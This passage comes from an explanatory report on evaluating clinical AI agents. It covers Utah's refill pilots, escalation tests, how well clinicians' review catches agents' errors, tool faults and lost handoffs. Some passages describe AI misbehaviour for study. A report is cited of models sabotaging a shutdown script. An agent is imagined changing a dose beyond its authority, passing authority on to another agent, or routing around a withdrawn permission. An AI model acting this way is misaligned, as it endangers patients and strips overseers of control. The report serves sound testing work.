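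The AI did not approve the other 28% of requests. Physicians agreed with 69% of those decisions and called 31% "overly cautious". So out of every 100 requests, the AI held back about nine that a physician would have approved. It also recommended between two and six renewals that a physician would not have approved on the information available, depending on whether a second opinion counts. These figures are rough. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since started an independent review.

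Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. Whether it should depends on how the harm of a wrong approval compares with that of an unnecessary escalation, which is as unknown here as it is for the benchmark. The company also has a commercial reason to favour approvals, since a patient who gets a quick renewal is more likely to come back. The state responds that its agreements treat escalation as the tool working correctly and that a company "gains nothing by escalating less".

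The pilots set different standards for giving an AI more independence. Legion's AI must agree with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. If Legion's standard uses a single reviewer, Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of it. Doctronic's agreement with the state sets no such minimum, but the state now requires 250 filled prescriptions in each group of drugs, rather than 250 in total, before physicians stop checking renewals in advance. Since Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 requests between January and September, at most two groups could have reached 250.

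Nolla's AI may start a treatment as well as continue one. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how it prescribes creams and gels for mild acne, using photographs and a questionnaire to choose from a fixed set of treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, checks those for the next 500 daily after the AI has issued them, and then reviews a weekly sample. The fixed set of treatments is a sensible limit because software can enforce it, but it doesn't help the AI recognise a rash that isn't acne.

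It is not entirely clear who could stop these programmes. Federal and state law technically bar AI from handling prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's product is a medical device that needed FDA review. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which oversees the state's doctors, complained that it learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the state's AI office.

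The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) discusses whether Doctronic should be required to have access to the patient's health record. This access could let the AI stop when a blood result is abnormal. The office's list of contract changes does not include this requirement.

### Blood pressure and insurance decisions

Doctronic's AI can already renew prescriptions for common blood-pressure drugs, including lisinopril, amlodipine and losartan. Managing high blood pressure requires much wider authority, because doctors usually change the dose or add drugs until the patient reaches a target. The US health research agency ARPA-H has a programme, Advocate, to build agents that manage cardiovascular disease, as Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare.

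An agent that adjusts doses would need more stopping conditions than one that only renews prescriptions. For example, after raising a patient's lisinopril dose, it would have to stop if she felt faint, if her potassium rose or if she became pregnant. It would also have to notice if a follow-up blood test was missed. There appears to be no test of whether agents notice such omissions over weeks of care.

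Unlike a refill agent, which does most harm when it approves a request it should have escalated, an agent that handles prior authorization for insurance does most harm when it refuses a request. Some rules already address this risk. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a licensed clinician to make any refusal based on medical need. Medicare's WISeR pilot, which began in six states in January 2026, lets technology companies use AI to screen requests for certain procedures, but only a licensed clinician may decide that a request fails Medicare's rules.

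WISeR pays the companies a share of the money that Medicare saves, which gives them a reason to favour refusals. A test of their systems would need to treat wrongly refusing treatment as the more serious error and weight each wrong refusal by the harm to the patient. It would also need cases where the evidence for coverage is in the chart but hard to find, because an agent that misses it will give a misleading summary to the clinician who decides. The escalation benchmark includes no coverage decisions.

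### What clinicians would accept

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs, three-quarters of them physicians. Support for AI prescribing without a clinician's sign-off was about 5% or less for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs. For refills of low-risk drugs, it was 23.5% if the patient's health was otherwise uncomplicated and 14% if it was complex. The Utah refill pilots therefore cover the only kind of autonomous prescribing that had noticeable support, though most of the clinicians surveyed did not favour even that.

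The survey also asked about an agent that stops and calls a clinician whenever its confidence falls below a set level. Clinicians preferred a version with calibrated confidence, meaning that when the agent reports 90% confidence, for example, it is right about 90% of the time. Without such a mechanism, 67.4% of respondents would not permit AI prescribing. On a scale from 1 (much less safe than an agent with no mechanism) to 5 (much safer), they rated a calibrated agent 3.71 on average and an uncalibrated one 2.06. They apparently thought that an unreliable warning was worse than none, perhaps because people would assume the agent was right whenever it gave no warning.

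Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that this demand will be hard to meet, at least with small models. The models' average stated confidence was between 83% and 95%, and it barely differed between right and wrong decisions. A tuned rule that escalated cases on low confidence alone changed none of the decisions. Larger models may be better calibrated, and developers can estimate confidence without asking the model. But a hospital can't assume that an agent's reported confidence is a working safety mechanism.

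Only 5.3% of the clinicians wanted AI companies to set the level at which an agent escalates, while 59.5% preferred a regulator, an independent clinical board or a similar body. In Utah, the company proposes the safety benchmarks, and the state's AI office and the licensing agency must approve them.

In their written comments, respondents were most concerned about liability. When LaRocco and colleagues described a patient who had a serious drug reaction, clinicians placed more responsibility on organisations than on individuals, but accepted more themselves if a clinician had agreed with the agent after it reported low confidence. Utah's arrangement fits this view poorly because every prescription is issued under a physician's licence, even if no physician has read it first.

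Most respondents worked in a single university-affiliated hospital system, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply. The survey measures what clinicians would accept, not what is safe. They could be too suspicious of a good agent, or too trusting of an agent they have used for a year without trouble.

### Can supervised practice replace a test?

Hospitals use supervised practice as well as written exams to decide what a trainee doctor may do. A supervisor watches the trainee perform a task and gradually steps back. In 2005, Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, named such tasks "entrustable professional activities". Utah's phases follow the same pattern. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) called each agreement "a controlled test" in its reply to the licensing board.

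There is a good case for this approach. Real patients describe symptoms in ways a benchmark's writers wouldn't think of, and they have real combinations of diseases and drugs. Supervised practice also shows how often an agent escalates needlessly in a particular clinic, which no general benchmark can. Physicians who check every renewal in advance can stop a bad one, so patients face little extra risk while the evidence accumulates. A state that waited for a validated test would wait years, while patients in counties with too few doctors went without their medicines.

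The main weakness of these review periods is that they can miss rare events. Suppose one request in 500 comes from a patient who mentions suicidal thoughts. The chance that no such patient appears among the first 250 requests is 0.998^250, or about 61%. Even after all 1,250 requests in Legion's two review periods, it is about 8%. An agent that always missed suicidal thoughts could therefore be allowed to work independently before anyone saw it fail. A benchmark can avoid this problem by including 50 such patients from the start.

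Like a success rate, an agreement rate doesn't show how serious the errors were. More than 98% agreement on 250 requests allows up to four disagreements, any of which could concern a suicidal patient. Doctronic also rates its disagreements for risk, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported about three months into the pilot that none rated higher than "minor-to-moderate". These ratings are more informative than a percentage alone, although Doctronic supplied the analysis. Both measures are useful only if the reviewing physician notices the agent's errors.

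The comparison with trainees also fails in other ways. A trainee has passed years of exams before she sees her first patient, so supervised practice supplements tests of her knowledge rather than replacing them. A supervisor can also reasonably expect a doctor who handles thyroid refills well to be alarmed by chest pain. The escalation benchmark gives little reason to expect this of an agent, since models that handled nearly every clean request correctly failed when one fact in the request was changed. A developer can also replace an agent's underlying model overnight, and what supervisors learned about the old model may no longer apply.

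Supervised practice therefore provides good evidence about how an agent handles common cases, but weak evidence about whether it stops when a rare condition requires it to. Hospitals could combine the two methods by adding fictional patients to the real queue, each with a planted reason to escalate, without telling the reviewing physicians which patients are fictional. The pharmacy would need a way to recognise and discard any orders for them.

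### Scope creep, passing authority on and withdrawal

Agents can exceed their authority gradually, through steps that each seem helpful and follow from the last. Suppose the refill agent finds that the patient's thyroid test is 14 months old and books a new one, which the clinic allows. The result suggests that her dose is slightly low, so the agent asks how she feels, and she says she is tired. The agent then renews the prescription at the next dose up, although nobody asked for a dose change.

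This is scope creep, and it appears to have no test. Li and colleagues found six general benchmarks of autonomy and loss of control, but none seems to measure how much more broadly an agent interprets its job over a long clinical task. PhysicianBench has tasks of suitable length, but it scores whether the agent did everything required, which rewards initiative. Testers could reuse its tasks with a written limit on the agent's authority, and record the first step that crosses the limit and how many steps came before it. They would also need tasks of different lengths to learn whether agents that keep to their limits for 10 tool calls lose track of them after 50.

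There is also no test for how agents pass authority to each other. The refill agent might ask a pharmacy's agent to deal with a shortage of 50-microgram tablets, and the pharmacy's agent might switch the patient to 75-microgram tablets. The refill agent had no authority to change the dose, so it could not pass that authority on. But the pharmacy's agent may have permission to substitute products, and its software has no way to detect that the request came from an agent with narrower limits. A test would need two agents with different permissions and a task they could finish only by combining those permissions. To pass, the agents would have to leave the task unfinished and tell a clinician.

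The closest work on withdrawing permissions concerns shutting a model down completely. In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, reported that some OpenAI models had sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. A clinic would more often need to withdraw one permission and leave the rest in place. For example, after a manufacturer recalls a batch of levothyroxine, the clinic might stop the agent from renewing prescriptions for that drug but let it keep renewing others.

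To test withdrawal, a tester could suspend the permission at different points in a request: before the agent reads the laboratory result, just before it writes the order, and after it sends the order but before the pharmacy dispenses the drug. If the clinic's software blocks the order, the tester should check whether the agent tries another route, such as a message asking the pharmacist to fill the prescription anyway. If the agent has already sent the order, it should report this to someone who can cancel the order. It should also tell the patient that her refill isn't coming.

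## Whether clinicians' review catches an agent's errors

Most deployments rely on a person who approves the agent's work before or soon after it takes effect. If the refill agent drafts a double dose of levothyroxine, the patient is still safe unless the physician reviewing it also misses the error. A clinic therefore needs to test the agent and its reviewer together. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026) argue in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* that hospitals should assess a kidney-care agent as part of a system that includes its human overseers.

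A clinician who reviews an agent's work adds safety only when her mistakes differ from the agent's. If a missing blood result misled the agent in 20 cases and would also mislead her in 15 of them, she can catch at most five of the errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats the overlap between their mistakes as the deciding factor in whether review works. It also notes that official guidance repeatedly calls for human oversight but rarely specifies where to put it or how to tell whether it is working.

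Researchers have tested at least one agent together with its reviewer. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), actors playing patients consulted either g-AMIE, an agent that interviews patients, or a human clinician working under the same restrictions. A primary care physician then edited and approved the note and the message to the patient. With this design, testers can score what the patient would have received. They also need to know where the errors are to measure what share of them a reviewer catches.

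### Review as a detection task

Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard way to score people who look for rare problems. CHAI cites a 2025 paper by Langer, Baum and Schlicker that applies it to AI oversight. Suppose a clinic's agent drafts 1,000 refill decisions, 20 of which contain a harmful error. The reviewer catches 70% of the errors and wrongly stops 5% of the sound drafts.

| | Reviewer stops the draft | Reviewer approves the draft |
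|---|---|---|
| Harmful error (20 drafts) | Hit: 14 | Miss: 6 |
| Sound (980 drafts) | False alarm: 49 | Correct approval: 931 |

Six harmful errors get through. The catch rate alone doesn't show how good the reviewer is, because she could catch all 20 errors by stopping every draft. Signal detection theory therefore separates sensitivity, which is how well she can tell bad drafts from good ones, from response bias, which is how much evidence she needs before she stops one. With H as the hit rate and F as the false-alarm rate,

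sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. This reviewer has a d′ of about 2.2 and a c of about 0.6. Now suppose that a month later she catches only 40% of errors and wrongly stops 0.8% of sound drafts. Her d′ is still about 2.2, but her c has risen to 1.3. She can tell good drafts from bad as well as before, but she has become more reluctant to stop one. A clearer screen would do little for her. It would help a reviewer whose sensitivity was low.

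Reviewers have an understandable reason to become reluctant. Even at the start, only 14 of the 63 drafts that this one stopped contained a harmful error. If the developer improves the agent so that it makes five errors in 1,000 drafts, fewer than 4 in about 53 will. The number of errors that reach patients depends on both the agent and the reviewer's attention:

| Harmful errors per 1,000 drafts | Share caught | Errors that get through |
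|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 6 |
| 10 | 70% | 3 |
| 10 | 30% | 7 |
| 5 | 70% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 40% | 3 |

An agent that makes half as many errors can thus lead to more harm if its reviewer becomes careless enough to miss 7 errors instead of 6. A large enough improvement avoids this, since an agent that makes only 5 errors leaves fewer uncorrected with no reviewer than the original agent did with a good one.

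In two studies that did not involve AI, people missed more targets when targets were rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did. After later experiments, the same laboratory attributed most of the change to response bias. In a 2013 breast screening study by Karla Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers that the researchers had slipped into their ordinary workload, but 12% in a session where half the cases had cancer.

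### Experiments with flawed drafts and wrong advice

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the experiment closest to everyday approval, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the replies contained significant errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the flawed replies without any edits. One draft treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only five physicians noticed. If clinicians caught 35% of errors, 13 of the 20 harmful errors in the refill example would get through.

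Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other group's (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of participants used it.

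The 14-point drop is an average over all six cases. If the three sound recommendations had the same effect in both groups, the drop on the three flawed ones was about 28 points. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have without AI.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of a possible remedy, in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating supplied by three other language models and shown with a coloured traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This remedy probably works well for errors that researchers insert on purpose,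 but less well for mistakes that language models tend to share, because the three models could rate the wrong advice as accurate.

Both trials tested a chatbot. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, which searches medical texts, checks whether it has found enough and searches again if not. This makes it an agent under a broad definition, though it places no orders. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answer with its sources and could change their own.

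Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. Out of 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the cited sources supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted themselves may have been more easily convinced by the sources, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a reviewer who checks a draft by glancing at its references can be misled.

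Other kinds of explanation have mixed effects too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports a 2026 study in which radiologists did best when the model showed step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, a format more familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

### The case that review works

People can correct most of a machine's errors under the right conditions. The review *For the record* reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures appear to come from a 2018 study by Li Zhou and colleagues, in which professional transcriptionists corrected the notes before the doctors who had dictated them signed. If so, two careful readers achieved this reduction, and one of them already knew what the note should contain.

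Specialists who examine the evidence for themselves also resist bad advice fairly well. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized crossover trial in which pathologists read slides with and without an image model, which is not an agent. Only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%, met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an incorrect prediction. But the model was wrong only 120 times, so the harm rate was 10% in the cases where it could have misled the pathologists. They still did much better than the physicians who reviewed the draft messages.

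There is also some evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial in which software couldn't reliably identify which notes came from doctors who had a chatbot's help. This suggests that doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments, although the trial doesn't show what they would do with a wrong one. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in pilots of AI-drafted replies, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. Clinicians who edit that much are at least reading the drafts, but they may change a message's tone and leave a clinical error in place.

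### The case that review is a formality

Thorough review takes time that clinicians rarely have. In a simulation cited in *For the record*, they needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, or seven and a half hours per 100 notes. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that correcting an AI draft may take longer than writing the reply, based on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors.

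Even good drafts take time to check. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports and rated them about as good as their own. They changed only an estimated 8.3% of the text but noticed no significant time savings, because they still had to verify everything. The paper calls this the accountability paradox. A clinician can save time by checking less, and the record will look the same. A vendor that promises both large time savings and full clinical review should have to show how long a review takes.

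Adding a person doesn't reliably improve on the AI's own decisions. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomized trial published in 2026 by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. But doctors using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. If they had caught most of the AI's errors and added few of their own, they should have outperformed it.

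The favourable results mostly come from settings where the reviewer could check the facts directly, because she had dictated the note or had the slide in front of her. To check a refill, a physician has to open the chart and look for the blood result. The physicians who reviewed draft messages could have spotted some of the errors from the message alone, and most still missed them. Routine approval of an agent's orders is probably more like reviewing those messages than like the pathologists' task, so a clinic shouldn't assume a catch rate of 70% without measuring it.

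Hospitals could also have a second language model check the agent's work, but it may miss omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. Eight designs of LLM judge scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Random guessing would give 50%.

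The judges did better when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the sound ones. Another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both versions have a d′ of about 1.2, so the second detects more omissions mainly because it has a lower threshold for flagging notes. With either version, the clinician would still have to find most of the missing facts.

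### Sign-off and the kinds of intervention

CHAI proposes that an authenticated person should attest to an agent's output before it enters the EHR, and that the record should mark which data the agent added or changed. The marks would help more than the attestation, because a reviewer could use them to find the one changed dose in a long medication list, and a doctor who opens the chart a year later could see that the entry began with an agent. Attestation helps to settle who is liable, but it doesn't prove that the person who approved the entry checked the data behind it, such as a blood result.

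A sign-off screen could show more of the agent's work. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes Decision2Care, which records the evidence available at each stage and the probability the agent assigned to each option. The clinician can then approve, modify or reject the proposed order. The researchers have tested it only on past cases and note that nobody yet knows how clinicians would use the record or how much review would cost.

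Hospitals will also want to count how often people step in. CHAI separates three kinds of intervention and recommends reporting each one:

- required review, where policy sends the case to a person whatever the agent does;
- appropriate escalation, where the agent hands over because of a safety concern or uncertainty;
- rescue, where a person corrects or takes over a task that the agent should have completed.

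Only rescue counts as a failure of the agent. A single intervention rate adds all three together, as two invented refill agents show:

| Per 1,000 requests | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Required review | 50 | 50 |
| Appropriate escalation | 60 | 10 |
| Rescue | 10 | 60 |
| Intervention rate | 12% | 12% |

Agent B needed rescue six times as often as Agent A. If the two handled similar patients, Agent B probably failed to escalate about 50 cases that it should have. A manager who set a target of 8% could meet it by discouraging Agent A's escalations, which would make Agent A more dangerous.

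Like the hospital measure of wrong-patient orders, the rescue count includes only failures that somebody noticed. Sixty rescues could mean 86 failures and a reviewer who catches 70% of them, or 200 failures and a reviewer who catches 30%. A fall from 60 rescues to 30 could mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewer is catching a smaller share of its failures, and the count alone can't show which. CHAI gives no benchmark for any of the three kinds.

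### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

Under selective review, software accepts the cases where the agent seems reliable and sends the rest to a clinician. The software makes this check at the end of the case, whether or not the agent decided to escalate. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested such a system in November with a small model that a hospital can run on its own computers.

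The agent takes a history, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis. The software then shows the same model only the evidence collected, hiding the diagnosis and the agent's reasoning so that a persuasive explanation can't influence the result. The model rates whether the evidence is enough to support a diagnosis, on a five-level scale from "Not sufficient at all" to "Fully sufficient". The software calculates a score between 0 and 1 from the probability the model gives to each level, corrected for the model's tendency to favour certain options. Asking the model directly for its confidence worked poorly, because it answered 0.95 or 1.0 in more than 60% of cases.

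The agent made 88 wrong diagnoses on 551 acute cases. The software accepted the half of the diagnoses with the highest scores, and 98.91% of those were right. About three of the errors were in the accepted half, and the other 85 (96.59%) were in the half left for clinicians to review. The 96.59% measures how well the software sorted the cases, and clinicians might not have corrected all 85 errors.

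A clinician who catches 70% of the errors she sees would leave about 26 uncorrected if she reviewed all 551 cases. If she reviewed only the doubtful half, she would leave about 25.5 there, plus three in the half she didn't review, for a total of 28.5. Selective review therefore halves her work but leaves slightly more errors if her catch rate stays the same. It would leave fewer if her catch rate rose above roughly 72.5%. This is quite plausible, since errors make up 31% of the doubtful half compared with 16% of all the cases, and she would have twice as long for each case, but researchers would have to test this with real clinicians.

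Before launch, a hospital tests the system on local cases and allows automatic acceptance only if it can be statistically confident that at least 95% of the accepted diagnoses are right. If the system fails this test, the agent works through each case five times and the software looks for agreement. If that fails too, every case goes to a clinician. Cases of acute abdominal pain needed the five runs. Clinicians had to review every case in a set from many specialties, where the agent was right only 48% of the time, and every liver tumour case when imaging findings were missing. Repetition can't help if the agent reaches the same wrong diagnosis every time.

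Qiu and colleagues' study is a research benchmark that covers diagnoses, not orders or messages. Its 95% target would allow up to five errors in every 100 diagnoses that no clinician sees, however dangerous those errors are.

### Review after months of use

The trial in Pakistan gave physicians only 75 minutes, and the message experiment had only 18 drafts. A clinician who works with an agent may approve thousands of drafts, nearly all of them sound, and no study appears to have measured how well clinicians review after six months of such work. Clinicians can come to trust a system quickly. In an earlier experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions from a supposed AI system, then 40 more, 12 of which were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when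 it was right.

Clinicians' skills may also change over months of using AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect growths during colonoscopy. When doctors worked without the AI, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the centres could explain some of the drop. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends how to design experiments on the effects of repeated use.

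The healthcare experiments also gave reviewers finished answers or drafts, but an agent's mistake may lie many steps earlier, such as when it opened the wrong chart. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studies how people find errors in the work of agents that operate a computer, but outside healthcare. There is therefore no healthcare test of whether reviewers catch errors in an agent's earlier steps, and no test in any field of how well review works after months of use.

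The most direct way to test clinicians' review would be to plant errors among the real drafts, much like adding fictional patients to test escalation. Testers would then know in advance which errors reviewers should catch. Counting real errors is unreliable because the total depends heavily on who counts. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes from three AI scribes already in use and found failures in 28% to 97% of a sample, depending on the standard applied.

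The main obstacle is the number of drafts required. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 50%, testers would need about 90 planted errors in the first month and another 90 in the sixth. If they planted errors in only one draft in 100, to avoid making reviewers unusually alert, they would need about 9,000 drafts in each of those months. A single clinic would struggle to produce that many, but a large health system could pool drafts from its clinics, as long as it reported the average catch rate rather than each doctor's.

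## Errors and hostile instructions passed on from records, tools and other agents

An agent can follow every rule and still harm a patient if the information it works from is wrong. Suppose the refill agent requests the latest thyroid test, and the laboratory's system returns a normal result from two years ago because the newer, abnormal one hasn't loaded yet. The agent renews the levothyroxine and writes in the chart that the patient's thyroid function is normal. A scheduling agent reads that note and cancels her repeat blood test. A month later, a physician opens the chart and finds two entries that support each other, although both are based on the same outdated result.

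*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) points out that an agent's loop of reasoning and acting can turn a momentary mistake into a committed action. The false information behind such a mistake may come from an ordinary fault, or someone may have planted it.

### How far an error travels

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs of general-purpose agents back to their first mistake. The first visible symptom appeared a median of five recorded steps after the mistake. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. In one of the systems, Magentic-One, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the mistake, but the agents never used it. In the refill example, that evidence would be the date on the old result.

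An error can also become harder to recognise as agents pass it on. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied a chain of four agents that extracted figures from companies' filings, calculated changes, wrote a report and reviewed it. They altered 346 numbers in the first agent's output. GPT-4o, which couldn't see the filings, flagged 72.0% of the altered numbers in that output but only 50.9% in the final report. By then, a wrong figure had often become a percentage change or part of a sentence about a trend. Similarly, an agent could turn a wrong thyroid value into "stable on current dose".

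When software checked the numbers against the source at every handoff, 16.2% of the errors remained in the final report, compared with 58.4% when it checked only at the end. The comparison is biased towards early checks because the final check could flag errors but not correct them. In another of Singh and Pawar's experiments, software that compared the final report with the source flagged 67.1% of the errors. A late check can therefore be useful if it uses the original data and someone acts on the errors it flags.

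### The arithmetic of long tasks

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that it gets all 20 steps of a task right is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82.

Nearly one run in five would contain an error. For a PhysicianBench task, which takes about 27 tool calls, the same formula gives 0.76.

The steps in a real task are rarely independent, partly because some patients are harder than others. Suppose an agent gets every step right for the 80% of patients with simple charts and 95% of steps right for the rest. It still averages 99% per step, and the share of 20-step runs without an error is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95^20, or about 87%. That is better than the 82% expected if every step had an independent 1% chance of error, but the errors all fall on the patients with complicated charts, whose runs go wrong 64% of the time.

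The formula also leaves out recovery from errors. An agent that noticed and fixed half of its errors would finish about 90% of 20-step tasks without a lasting mistake. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Newer models may do better, but an error rate per step doesn't measure recovery.

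Assuming independence is even riskier for checks. Singh and Pawar's three checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors. Together they missed 23.1%, rather than the 10.6% expected if they had been independent, because the later checks mostly flagged errors that the first had already caught. *Beyond Federated Learning* (2026) argues that clinical agents with similar designs may also tend to invent the same false facts. A hospital that has a second agent check the first shouldn't multiply their error rates unless it has measured how often both are wrong together.

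### When a tool misbehaves

In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested agents in November with fault injection, which means deliberately introducing faults into a tool or record to see how the agent responds. Their benchmark, MedToolFault, covers six classes of failure.

| Class | How it could affect the refill agent |
|---|---|
| Interface drift | The laboratory system has renamed a search field and rejects the agent's request |
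| Transient failure | The record system returns an error once but would work on a second try |
| Stale or incomplete evidence | An old thyroid result comes back instead of the latest one |
| Patient mismatch | The reply contains another patient's results |
| Conflicting sources | A preliminary result disagrees with the final one |
| Ambiguous write | The agent sends the order, and the connection times out before any confirmation arrives |

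The main experiment used 255 test tasks from MedAgentBench and 806 task-fault pairs. It and the follow-up experiments produced 127,861 evaluations, but these are repeated runs on a limited set of tasks and patients. Unprotected agents failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of runs with an injected fault, counting only tasks they could solve without one. These rates include runs in which the agent never reached the faulty tool, so agents that did reach it probably failed more often.

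A run counted as a success only if the answer was right, the record contained every required change and the agent had made no forbidden change. Forbidden changes included writing to the wrong patient's record, placing a duplicate or unnecessary order, and entering the wrong content. An agent that omitted a required order failed the task but made no forbidden change. MedAgentBench's original scoring can't detect a duplicate that results from a lost confirmation, because it checks an order's content without carrying out the order.

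Ambiguous writes are difficult because the agent can't tell whether an order reached the record before the connection failed. If it resends an order that arrived, it creates a duplicate, but if it doesn't resend one that was lost, the patient gets no tablets. In 60 cases where the order had gone through, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode created five duplicates. With a simple policy of retrying, it created 51.

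Zhan and colleagues also built MedGuard, software that sits between the agent and its tools. After a timeout, it searches the record for a new matching order and resends the order only if it finds none. With MedGuard, no model created a duplicate in those 60 cases. Across all the faults, MedGuard raised success by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points on tasks the agents could otherwise solve. Written instructions were less reliable. Under faults, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 53.8% of runs without help, 51.2% with a checklist of what to verify and 71.8% with MedGuard.

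But more successes did not always come with fewer forbidden changes to the record. Among the 202 fault-injected runs that required a change to the record, MedGuard cut forbidden changes from 67 to 5 for one model but raised them from 125 to 174 for Llama-3.1-8B. In a separate set of tasks, it eliminated Qwen3.5-9B's forbidden changes but cut its successes from 481 to 297 out of 732. MedGuard replaced detailed error messages with generic ones, which probably left the agent unable to correct its requests. A hospital would need to measure both successes and forbidden changes before installing such software.

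The patient-mismatch class is a research benchmark for one cause of wrong-patient errors, where a tool returns another patient's data. It doesn't test whether an agent opens the wrong chart on its own. The models tested were small ones that anyone can download, so the failure rates of frontier models under these faults remain unknown.

Records can also change while agents are using them. If a physician changes the levothyroxine dose at 9:01, an agent that read the chart at 9:00 and one that reads it at 9:02 will work from different doses. CHAI calls this gap "concurrent EHR read consistency". Zhan and colleagues ran the two closest existing tests, which cover writing to the record. When the record system temporarily hid a completed order from MedGuard's check, all four models failed all 60 cases. When another program wrote an equivalent order at the same time, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 60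 of 120 cases with MedGuard and 3 without it.

### What a handoff loses

An agent that takes over a case usually receives a summary of the earlier work. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such summaries preserve a requirement to stop. In its business tasks, a first agent correctly noted that an action needed an approval that nobody had given. A model then wrote a handoff for another agent, which acted on it without seeing the original policy.

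When the handoff stated the stop directly, no agent took the forbidden action. After several rounds of summarising, 97.2% of handoffs had lost or weakened the stop, and agents took the forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. When the handoff left the missing approval for someone else to deal with, those figures were 76.7% and 60.8%. In the refill example, "do not renew until a clinician has seen the thyroid result" might become "thyroid result awaiting review".

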